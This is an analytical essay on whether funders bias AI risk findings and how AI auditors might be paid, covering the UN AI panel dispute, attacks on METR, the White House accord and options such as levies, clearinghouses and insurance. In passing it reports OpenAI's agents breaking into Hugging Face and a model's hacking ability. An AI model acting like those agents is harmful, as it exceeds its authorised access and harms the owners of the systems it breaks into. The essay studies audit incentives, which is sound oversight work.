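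Redwood, which Coefficient Giving funds to work on dangerous AI, was much more doubtful about an early date than Anthropic. Redwood made its estimate before METR published a report that has since moved the AI Futures Project closer to Anthropic's view. Redwood's forecast will score an excellent 0.004 if powerful AI in Redwood's sense doesn't arrive by early 2027, and a terrible 0.88 if it does. Anthropic's prediction will be harder to score unless the company says how likely it thought powerful AI was by then and exactly what would count.

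## Does knowing the funder change whether people believe a finding?

Most findings about AI risk are never checked against outcomes the way a dated forecast is, so readers look for other signs of whether to believe them. The funder's name is often the easiest to check. But readers can be wrong about whether money biased a finding. Investors trusted inflated mortgage ratings before 2008, and a reader can just as easily reject a sound test because they dislike the donor.

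### When the funder should matter

The earlier test for dangerous AI models raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, in a group where 20% of models are dangerous. Suppose an evaluator whose payer wants clean results uses a more lenient version, which raises an alarm for 60% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones.

| What the evaluator reports | Chance of danger, if the evaluator is neutral | Chance of danger, if the evaluator is lenient |
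|---|---|---|
| Clean result | 5.3% | 9.5% |
| Alarm | 66.7% | 75.0% |

A reader who knows about the leniency should put less weight on a clean result and more on an alarm, because the alarm went against the payer's interest. But even the lenient evaluator's clean result should lower the reader's estimate of the chance of danger from 20% to 9.5%. A reader who ignores that result because a company paid for it stays at 20%, about twice what the evidence supports.

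The funder's name is useful here because the reader can't see how the evaluator set the threshold. If the evaluator published the threshold, the tasks and the model's answers, the reader could judge the test directly and would learn little more from the name, except for a clue to which tests nobody ran.

Discounting a finding because of its funder becomes a way to avoid the evidence when readers do it only to findings they dislike, or when they can't name a step at which the money could have changed the result. One example is a response to *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy that created it*, a Transformer investigation. Asked for comment, a spokesman named Leamer said that Transformer's staff "are funded by and have worked for" groups on an "ideological crusade". Transformer does get most of its money from Coefficient Giving, and it disclosed its donors. But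 its donors have no bearing on whether the nonprofit sent its money to the consultancy.

### How doctors react to a funder's name

The best-known experiment on this comes from medicine. For *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012), researchers invited 503 American specialists in internal medicine to read short summaries of trials of three made-up drugs, and 269 took part. They randomly varied each trial's rigor, through features such as size, blinding and dropout rate. They also varied the funding statement, which named either a drug company or the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the American government's medical research agency), or was missing.

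The doctors' odds of being more willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a highly rigorous trial as after a moderately rigorous one. The funder also made a difference. When a drug company was named as the funder, the odds were about two thirds of what they were with no funding statement, and about half of what they were when the NIH was named. According to Medical Xpress (2012), Kesselheim said the doctors marked down high-quality and low-quality industry studies by similar amounts.

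The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reports that this worried the researchers, who thought that rigour should be a primary reason to believe a trial and its funding disclosure should not. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a commentary on NEJM's own blog, sided with the doctors. They have a good argument, because Cochrane's reviewers found that company-sponsored trials did as well as others on standard quality checks but still favoured the sponsor more often. A doctor who sees two equally rigorous summaries therefore has some reason to trust the company's less. The experiment can't show whether these doctors discounted by the right amount, because the trials were hypothetical and had no true results to compare with their judgements.

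Two later experiments found much smaller effects. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) used summaries of 75 real trials, all industry-funded and favourable to the drug. They randomly assigned 354 French general practitioners to read one summary with no mention of funding, with the funder's name, or with both the funder's name and the authors' financial ties. The doctors then rated their confidence in the conclusion from 0 to 10. Compared with no disclosure, average confidence was 0.2 points higher when only the funder was named and 0.4 points lower when the authors' ties were also disclosed. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the second runs from 1.3 points lower to 0.4 higher, so a modest loss of confidence remains possible.

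*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, an experiment with 395 Dutch psychiatrists, also found no link between disclosing industry funding and how reliable they thought a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic drug was. They were more critical when the result was positive, whoever had paid for the trial. Psychiatrists with more research experience found the trial less credible, while those who saw drug company representatives or received drug company money found it more credible.

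One likely reason for the disagreement is that Kesselheim's doctors knew the trials were imaginary and that the study was about funding disclosure, while the French doctors didn't know that researchers were comparing different disclosures. A funding disclosure in small print may have little effect on readers until somebody points it out, as somebody usually does in arguments about AI.

### When disclosure changes the advice

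Disclosing a conflict of interest can also affect the person who has it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), some participants advised others on how much money was in a jar of coins. The advisers could study the jar closely, while the people they advised saw it only briefly and from a distance. Some advisers earned more if the other person guessed too high, and they exaggerated more when the researchers disclosed this. Cain and colleagues suggest that these advisers felt the disclosure gave them moral permission to exaggerate, and that they also expected the other person to discount their advice.

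The people they advised did allow for the conflict, but not by enough. To see how this can do harm, suppose a jar holds $20. Without disclosure, the adviser says $24, the other person takes off $1 and guesses $23. With disclosure, the adviser says $28, the other person takes off $3 and guesses $25. The warning has tripled the discount and increased the error from $3 to $5. (These amounts are invented.)

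The evidence that disclosure harms the recipient is mixed. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported a later experiment by the same researchers, and Sunita Sah published a direct replication of it in 2019. A public database of replications lists hers as successful, but both studies found little or no evidence that disclosure made people discount the advice more or guess less accurately. That is less alarming than the 2005 result, but it gives little reason to favor disclosure, since a warning is meant to make people adjust.

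AI evaluators face pressures that these advisers didn't. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) points out that nothing else in the 2005 experiment discouraged the advisers from exaggerating. METR publishes many reports under its own name, and if someone exposed an exaggeration in one, readers would find the next report harder to believe. Still, relying on disclosure alone, as many institutions do, would be unwise. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy either includes disclosure or consists only of it.

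### The dispute over the UN's scientific panel

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which gives governments a shared assessment of the evidence. In the panel's founding resolution, the Assembly had asked Secretary-General António Guterres to support it from existing resources. According to a UN transcript, a journalist told Guterres there weren't any, and he replied that he was sure he could find the money. The panel's donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth.

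The panel named these donors in its first report that July. Five researchers at a Swedish university complained in their paper *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the panel gave no amounts or conditions and published no declarations of its members' interests, but added that this was "not evidence of capture".

The dispute sharpened in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

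That acknowledgement proves less than it may seem to. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel says that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and that the UN doesn't review or approve their findings. According to Kahl's *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026), officials assessed the candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal from certain discussions. The UN therefore expects some of its experts to have conflicts, but outsiders can't check how well it manages them. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

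Some panel members' ties to AI companies are public. When the UN announced the members, CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* identified one as a research director at Google DeepMind and another as a scientist at Microsoft. Kahl describes a less direct tie involving Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair. The British government's Alignment Project, whose partners include AI companies, awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded. Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board. The government told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants, but didn't answer a question about what the board's members had declared. Kahl presents this as a question for the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio.

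The claim that any of these ties influenced what the panel wrote is an inference. The more useful criticisms are about the content, and a reader can assess them without knowing who paid. flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* objects that the panel's claims about the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model rest on two Anthropic web pages and a blog post by one of Anthropic's partners. That is a good reason to want better evidence, but it doesn't show that the claims are false.

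Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticise the panel's first short brief, from September, on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They question the panel's choice of incident and its framing, arguing that the panel treated a company's careless engineering as a mysterious failing of a model, which draws attention away from the company's legal liability. They accept that the break-in happened, and neither they nor flyingpenguin trace a factual error to a donor.

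The critics disclosed ties of their own. Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published both articles, has received money from the Omidyar Network. To be consistent, anyone who rejects the panel's work because of that donor should also reject these criticisms.

### The attack on AI safety groups

The other dispute began after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a series of posts that drew more than 173 million views. Many people called for outside evaluators, and others attacked the evaluators' motives. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a self-reinforcing system in which safety groups publicise alarming incidents, donors pay for journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power. This argument resembles Bak-Coleman's about a network of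 donors, companies and evaluators, but adds the charge that its members want to control speech. Bass (2026) was more specific, accusing METR in a post on X of depending on donors whose wealth is in Anthropic shares.

| Accusation | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Investors in AI companies support the groups that assess them (Foundation for Freedom Online) | Several major AI safety donors invested early in Anthropic | The assessments serve the investors |
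| METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" (Bass) | METR accepts free tokens but no fee; an unnamed nonprofit holds Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake | METR can't afford to harm Anthropic |
| Evaluators are too close to the companies (critics quoted by Curi) | A lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board | The marriage or the board seat affected the investigation |
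| METR is ideological and close to government (Foundation for Freedom Online) | METR works with RAND, a research organisation that gets over half its money from the US government | METR's politics affect its tests |

Readers would want to know about the marriage. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That rules out the simplest version of the conflict, but he could already have been discussing the job before the investigation ended. The Foundation for Freedom Online also mentions the RAND link and the chief executive's past support for open borders, which have very little bearing on whether METR can run a test.

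Bass's theory has a different weakness, because any METR finding can be made to fit it. On this theory, METR is protecting its donors' shares if it finds that a model is safe, and feeding what Bass calls the "AI Doom Machine" if it finds danger. Someone who believes this can dismiss a METR report without reading it. Yet METR's reports contain relevant evidence, including its public correction of the impression Anthropic had given about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. None of the accusations in the table identifies a test that METR ran badly or a number it got wrong.

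Six weeks later, Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for slowing AI development through political committees, charities and research groups. Some of the money is hard to trace. Transformer itself, in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, criticised Public First, a group that backs pro-safety candidates. Public First received $20 million from Anthropic that it can't use to influence federal elections, and it hasn't named the donors of at least $5.5 million of its election money. Voters have good reason to want those names, but people who plan a campaign and fund it secretly can still be right about the danger of AI.

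Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, examined the attackers in the same way. Writing for the newsletter Model Republic, he used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including one aimed at METR. Each spiked just after Coxon resigned. Johnston attributes much of the activity to accounts linked to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks backs Innovation Council Action, and that the group planned to score politicians on their support for President Trump's AI agenda.

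The links to industry are documented, but coordination is an inference. Many people reacting separately to the same news would also produce a sudden burst of posts, and Johnston acknowledges that some of the heaviest posters had no known ties to industry. He also looked for accounts already promoting the attacks, so his collection can't be used to estimate what share of all criticism comes from industry.

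Johnston concludes that the accusation "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". That may be fair, but it doesn't rebut the accusation. Even if Andreessen Horowitz pays for attacks on METR because it wants to avoid regulation, METR's donors may still have a stake in Anthropic.

### Which audience each payer loses

The two disputes suggest that any source of funding makes some readers distrust a finding, though which readers depends on the source. Company money raises doubts among people who already suspect the industry, such as Tucker and colleagues, who object to the UN panel's reliance on evidence from AI developers. Philanthropic money raises doubts among people who see the donors as a political movement. During the September backlash, according to Johnston, the White House shared a Pentagon post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Some White House officials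 and AI executives also told Curi that the existing evaluators are too close to the top AI companies, so METR's refusal to take the companies' money hasn't convinced them of its independence.

Government money has the most varied effect. The doctors in Kesselheim's study trusted the NIH more than a drug company, while the Foundation for Freedom Online treats RAND's federal funding as a reason to distrust METR. A government's name also probably helps less when the finding is about a foreign rival, as in the report on DeepSeek that the US Commerce Secretary introduced. Commercial income also raises doubts. An executive at the defence contractor Booz Allen complained to Curi that many AI evaluations concentrate on performance, and Curi attributes some of those evaluations to companies' efforts to market their models.

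These reactions come from officials, academics and campaigners, who may not represent the public. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling that suggests AI gained more public attention in one week of September than in the previous year. That polling measured how much people cared about AI, not whom they believed.

### Whether agreement between payers restores trust

If every funder is distrusted by some readers, one answer is to have several funders pay for studies of the same question. How much weight to give agreement between the studies depends on how independent the funders are of each other.

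The lenient evaluator's clean result left a 9.5% chance that the model was dangerous. If a second lenient evaluator runs its own test and also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.2%, assuming the two make their mistakes independently. If the second only repeats what the first reported, the chance stays at 9.5%. The second evaluator might instead have donors who fear AI, and raise an alarm for 90% of dangerous models and 25% of safe ones. A clean result from that evaluator would lower the chance from 9.5% to about 1.4%, so agreement is most informative when one of the two had a reason to disagree.

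By this standard, much of the apparent agreement about AI is weaker evidence than it looks. The UN panel's three sources on Mythos all trace back to Anthropic and its partner, and the panel's endorsement doesn't count as another independent source. Agreement about the Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence because OpenAI had good reason to wish it hadn't happened, outside investigators with different funders analysed it, and Tucker and colleagues accept the basic facts even though they reject the usual interpretation.

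Even real agreement won't persuade everyone. Readers who think donors, companies, evaluators and the UN all belong to one network will expect them to agree, and will take each new endorsement as more proof of the network. A result might persuade these readers if they, or someone they already trust, could reproduce it.

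## Which ways of paying reduce the distortion?

An AI company that commissions an outside examination normally picks the examiner and often pays for the work, an arrangement known as "auditee pays". In late 2026 the American government encouraged six companies to do more of it.

### The auditors due by 31 December

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), they agreed to put internal controls on their models and have an internal team check those controls. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess whether the controls work, and a committee of independent directors would hear from everyone involved. The Accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding and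 said AI companies should police themselves.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies added in December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

If each company hires its own auditor, it presumably also pays that auditor. The minimum standards apply to the companies' controls, not to the auditors. They are also internal standards, due a month after the auditors are hired, so a company could choose both its auditor and many of the criteria for passing.

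Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review and still keep the same promise as a company that invited a specialist with no ties to it. This gap is real, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may do them.

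### The main alternatives

| Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | What improves | What remains or gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies, through a pooled levy | The fund's managers | No single company controls the fee | Companies may jointly control the fund |
| AI companies, through a clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Leniency no longer wins clients | Companies can stay out if joining is voluntary |
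| Insurers | The insurer | The payer loses money if a test misses a danger | Little interest in losses above the policy's limit |
| Business customers | The customers, if they really do pay | More attention to faults in everyday use | Little interest in harm to outsiders |
| The company, under a supervised accreditor | The company, from an approved list | The worst evaluators lose their licence | Companies can still look for the most lenient name on the list |
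| Several funders, each below a cap | Varies | No one funder can close the evaluator | Funders may share the same views or investments |

Brundage and colleagues discuss most of these options in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They recommend accrediting and supervising auditors, but they don't recommend a particular way of paying them because there is little evidence about how well each would work. But they wanted progress away from direct payment by the end of 2026, which is also the Accord's deadline for six companies to hire their own auditors.

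### A levy on the industry

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put leading companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so the contributions would range from

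0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million to 0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million.

They say this is similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors.

A levy could also be based on revenue. OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year in 2025, according to the figure Lifland and Kokotajlo used to grade *AI 2027*. A levy of 0.1% would raise

0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million.

That is twice the annual budget of CAISI, the American government's testing centre. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound, so OpenAI's contribution would cover just under a quarter of that. Companies with combined revenue of $88 billion could pay for a second institute of the same size. OpenAI's revenue has presumably grown since 2025, and its contribution would grow with it.

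A levy on capital spending might collect little from a developer that rents its computers, while a levy on all of Google's revenue would mostly be a levy on advertising. A levy on total spending on computing for AI, rented or owned, would probably be fairer, though harder to check.

With a pooled fund, an evaluator that criticises Google doesn't lose a fee from Google. But the companies could still jointly gain control of the fund by appointing friendly managers or steering it away from questions that would embarrass all of them. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run it, with advice from both industry and civil society. They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, provide the first money, which would give the companies early influence over its design.

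If contributions are voluntary, the largest contributor can also threaten to leave. In Koivula and Tlaie's range, the biggest spender pays more than five times as much as the smallest. A levy fixed by law would remove that threat, because a company would owe the same amount whatever the evaluators found. The law could also limit how many of the fund's directors come from the industry.

A fund could set money aside for questions that no company wants to ask, such as whether heavy users become dependent on chatbots. This wouldn't happen automatically. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could "neglect the AI harms that most impact people" or protect AI companies more than the public.

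### The clearinghouse proposal

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a federal body called the Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, which would combine a pooled fund with control over who audits whom. The plan has four parts:

- **Fees.** AI companies that opt in would pay fees to finance the auditors. The money is also meant to help new auditing firms enter the market.
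- **Accreditation.** Auditors would have to meet minimum benchmarks and standards through a formal process.
- **Assignment.** The clearinghouse would match auditors to audits, so a company couldn't pick its own.
- **Oversight.** The government would directly oversee the auditing firms.

Assignment probably does the most to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Suppose there are ten accredited auditors. Eight of them miss 20% of dangerous models, and the other two, who use a more lenient test, miss 40%. A company that knows this and wants a clean result will hire one of the lenient two, so 40% of dangerous models will pass. If the clearinghouse draws auditors at random, the share that passes is

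0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%.

The longer-term effect may be larger. When companies choose their auditors, the two lenient ones get most of the work, so the others have a reason to copy them. In a random draw, each auditor can expect a tenth of the work however strict it is.

A purely random draw would waste expertise, though. Apollo Research specialises in deception by AI systems, and another evaluator, SecureBio, in biological risks, so swapping their assignments would make little sense. The clearinghouse could draw only from auditors with the right skills and exclude anyone with a conflict of interest. But if that left only two candidates, a company could guess which one it would get, and both would know they would soon be assigned to that company again.

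The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the plan because a company that expects a bad result can stay out, or leave after a harsh audit. Joining has to bring some benefit. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a related model in which companies volunteer for verification in return for a trusted signal and more legal certainty. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI. Such benefits would bring in more companies, but they would also make a pass more valuable, giving companies more reason to lobby whoever assigns the auditors.

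The Federation wants private auditors to do the work partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to use their expertise. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and an administration that can replace its head could change which auditors get accredited. CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Fixed terms and a published method of assignment would make such interference harder.

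The Federation commits to a payment model, which Brundage and colleagues won't do. The closest evidence on whether it is right to do so is the experiment in Gujarat, where random assignment, a central fund, a higher fixed fee and repeat checks together cut false pollution readings by 81%. The clearinghouse would have something like the random assignment and central fund. To match the rest, it would need to pay enough for a thorough audit and have someone else repeat a sample of the audits. Repeating one audit in five would add about 20% to the cost of testing.

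Brundage and colleagues are right that the evidence for the alternatives is thin. But other industries provide plenty of evidence that letting the interested party choose and pay causes problems, so the uncertainty is a reason to start with a trial and publish the results, not to keep the default. A trial would answer only some of the questions. The Gujarat trial had 473 plants, while six companies with four audits each would provide 24 audits a year, enough to reveal only a very large effect.

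### Insurers

An insurer that covers harm caused by an AI model loses money if a lenient test leads it to charge too little. If the test is too harsh, the insurer will charge too much and lose business to its rivals. Brundage and colleagues therefore think that payment by insurers deserves particular attention. (Two of their paper's 48 authors work at the AI Underwriting Company, which might benefit from such a system.)

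This works only for losses that the insurer would have to pay. Take the earlier example of an AI failure with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. If the policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected loss is

$1 billion / 10,000 = $100,000 a year.

The insurer wouldn't spend $1 million on a study of this failure, even if the study could prevent it entirely. Koivula and Tlaie similarly say that insurance is a weaker incentive for AI than for cars because AI risks are global. One flaw in a popular model could also lead thousands of customers to file claims at once, which is the kind of loss insurers try to avoid. Insurers have asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want those requests settled quickly.

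Liability laws could cover part of the gap. A developer that had to pay for all the damage its model caused would have a reason to want an accurate test. Anthropic, worth about $1.5 trillion in November, could in principle pay $100 billion in damages, but no law can make a company pay for a disaster that destroys the company and the courts.

An insurer also has little reason to publish what it learns, because rivals could use the results for free. The public would see at most the premium, so a legislature that relied on insurers would also need to require them to publish the audits.

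### Business customers

The Decoder reports the view that, without a government mandate, demands from business customers and insurers could push AI companies towards outside audits. Even when customers demand an audit, though, the supplier usually picks and pays the auditor. SOC 2, a common examination of how a company protects its customers' data, works this way. Desai describes a new service that combines SOC 2 with a certificate for AI agents and repeats the technical tests every quarter. Frequent retesting is useful because AI systems change quickly, but asking for such a certificate doesn't change who pays for it.

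Customers could pay directly if they pooled their money. Fifty banks that each contributed $40,000 could commission a $2 million examination of a model they all use, and they would have no reason to want a flattering report. Each bank would be tempted to let the others pay, but a banking regulator could require every bank that uses the model to contribute. The banks would still mostly ask about errors, fraud and leaks of their own data, not about harm to outsiders.

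### A supervised accreditor

After Enron collapsed, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar nonprofit for AI. It would set standards, certify auditors, inspect their work and decertify bad ones. The government would have final approval of its standards.

Supervision of this kind doesn't change who pays. American companies still pay their financial auditors, who now have to worry about the board as well as the client. An AI auditor that could lose its licence would have a reason to resist a client's pressure. But a company could still pick the most lenient licensed auditor, so the accreditor would do more good if someone other than the company chose the auditor.

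Several American proposals would set up some kind of supervised system. In July 2026 Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with input from industry. Finra, the model for this idea, is a private body that supervises American stockbrokers and gets its money from them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a section on independent verification. Fathom favours a competitive market of licensed verifiers, with standards set by the government. Competition could bring lower prices and better methods, but if companies choose the verifier, it could also reward verifiers for being easy to pass.

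A supervisor can also weaken over time. According to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*, the accounting board has proposed dropping some quality rules it adopted in 2024, including one that requires the largest auditors to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls. That rule may have cost more than it was worth, but the board proposed dropping it only two years after adopting it.

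Accreditation also needs agreed ways of telling good audits from bad ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. For now, an accreditor could check an auditor's staff, security and conflicts of interest more easily than the quality of its tests. Koivula and Tlaie suggest requiring auditors to have a track record in attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. That would keep out amateurs but also favour the few organisations that already have access to the companies.

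### Several funders with a cap on each

An evaluator can also limit how much of its income comes from any one payer. Brundage and colleagues note that rules for financial auditors typically treat a client as a possible threat to independence once the client provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees.

Such a cap is hard to meet because there are so few frontier AI companies. If all six signatories of the Accord hired the same evaluator and each paid the maximum, they would supply 90% of its income under a 15% cap and 60% under a 10% cap. The evaluator would have to find the rest elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher cap, or that evaluators could take on other clients and other work. But other work can create new conflicts of interest if evaluators advise the companies they audit.

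Capping the share of a recipient's money that can come from one donor could cost the field a lot of funding. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety, and all other donors gave roughly $140 million. If every recipient had refused to take more than half its money from one donor, Coefficient Giving could have given at most about $140 million. The field would have lost about $260 million, nearly half its funding.

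A cap would work better if it were introduced gradually as other donors grow, and if it applied to the origin of the money as well as to the donor. If four donors each provide a quarter of an evaluator's budget but all hold most of their wealth in Anthropic shares, the evaluator still depends on one company's success.

### Rules that help whoever pays

**Registering tests in advance.** Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. If the plan is public, a company can't quietly move the threshold from five dangerous tasks to eight after a model completes six. A register that covers every test also shows how many attempts came before a pass. In the earlier example, a reader who learns that a model failed twice before it passed should put the chance that it is dangerous at 78%, not 5.3%.

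Publishing the tasks would let a company train its model on them, so an evaluator could instead deposit a sealed, dated plan with a third party and publish it with the results. Auditors need to follow up on surprises, so the plan should allow changes as long as the report lists and explains them. Registering plans can't make anyone study neglected questions, but it would make those gaps easier to see.

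The contract could **guarantee the evaluator's right to publish**, whether or not the company agrees, after a set period, perhaps 60 days from when the company receives the draft. That would give the company time to fix security flaws and correct mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want the company's objections included in the record where appropriate, so that readers can see what it disputed.

A company might respond to such a clause by offering less access. Brundage and colleagues suggest a partial remedy borrowed from financial auditing. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it in the report, making a clean report harder to get.

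Rules can also make evaluators' access depend less on a company's goodwill. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice requires companies whose models could pose "systemic risks" to give outside evaluators free access for testing. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta hadn't signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January. But a signatory that cut off an evaluator after a bad report would at least have to find another or explain itself to the regulator.

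**Public contracts.** Brundage and colleagues favour standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop around for an evaluator. They note that OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for testing models before release. The most useful details to publish are who chose the evaluator, how much it earned, what it could examine and who could delay or redact the report. Experiments give mixed results on whether disclosing a funder's name helps readers. A contract is more informative than a name because readers can see where the payer could have affected the result.

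**Money for several years.** Long grants are popular with the groups that receive them, but they reduce the pressure to please a donor less than one might expect. In the earlier example, an unfamiliar study cut the chance of renewing a $1.5 million annual grant by ten percentage points, at an expected cost of $150,000. If the grant is worth $4.5 million over three years and the study still cuts the chance of renewal by ten points, the expected cost is

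0.10 × $4.5 million = $450,000.

The donor would probably judge three years of work together, so one study might matter only a third as much, which would bring the cost back to $150,000. The longer grant helps mainly by giving the evaluator time. If the evaluator displeases its donor in the first year, it has two more years to find another, and events may prove it right before the renewal. Grants that end in different years would also help, because the evaluator would never have to renew them all at once.

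Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. AEF-1's checklist covers only jobs that staff hold at the same time. In a field of a few hundred people, a long wait could exclude many of the best candidates, so Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent AI company employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no such tie. The lead auditor could be a figurehead. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings might prevent this, and it has improved results in financial auditing.

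### Too few auditors and too many small companies

None of these arrangements will work without enough people to do the audits. Brundage and colleagues think outside organisations could probably provide basic audits for all frontier developers, but not the most thorough kind. The EU's code requires outside evaluations only if a company can find a qualified evaluator. That is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a company could avoid an audit by not looking hard for an evaluator.

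A levy would help with the shortage because it could pay for training before the audits become compulsory. Large accounting and security firms could also handle the parts of an audit that need less knowledge of AI, such as checking who can enter a data centre, leaving the specialists free to study the models.

AI companies have the people most qualified to review AI models. Curi reports that Musk suggested American and Chinese companies could review each other's models, which some people think unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely. A rival would know where to look and would have a motive to find faults. But it would also learn trade secrets, and two companies that regularly reviewed each other might both decide to be lenient.

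Desai worries that audits could become too expensive for small firms. A $2 million audit would take 20% of a year's revenue from a company that earns $10 million, but only 0.01% from one that earns $20 billion. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some start-ups might abandon a product rather than pay for an audit. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would cost the small company $10,000, and the fund could pay for its audit if its model were dangerous enough to need one. Most small companies build products on somebody else's model, so one good audit of that model could spare many of them repeating the same tests.
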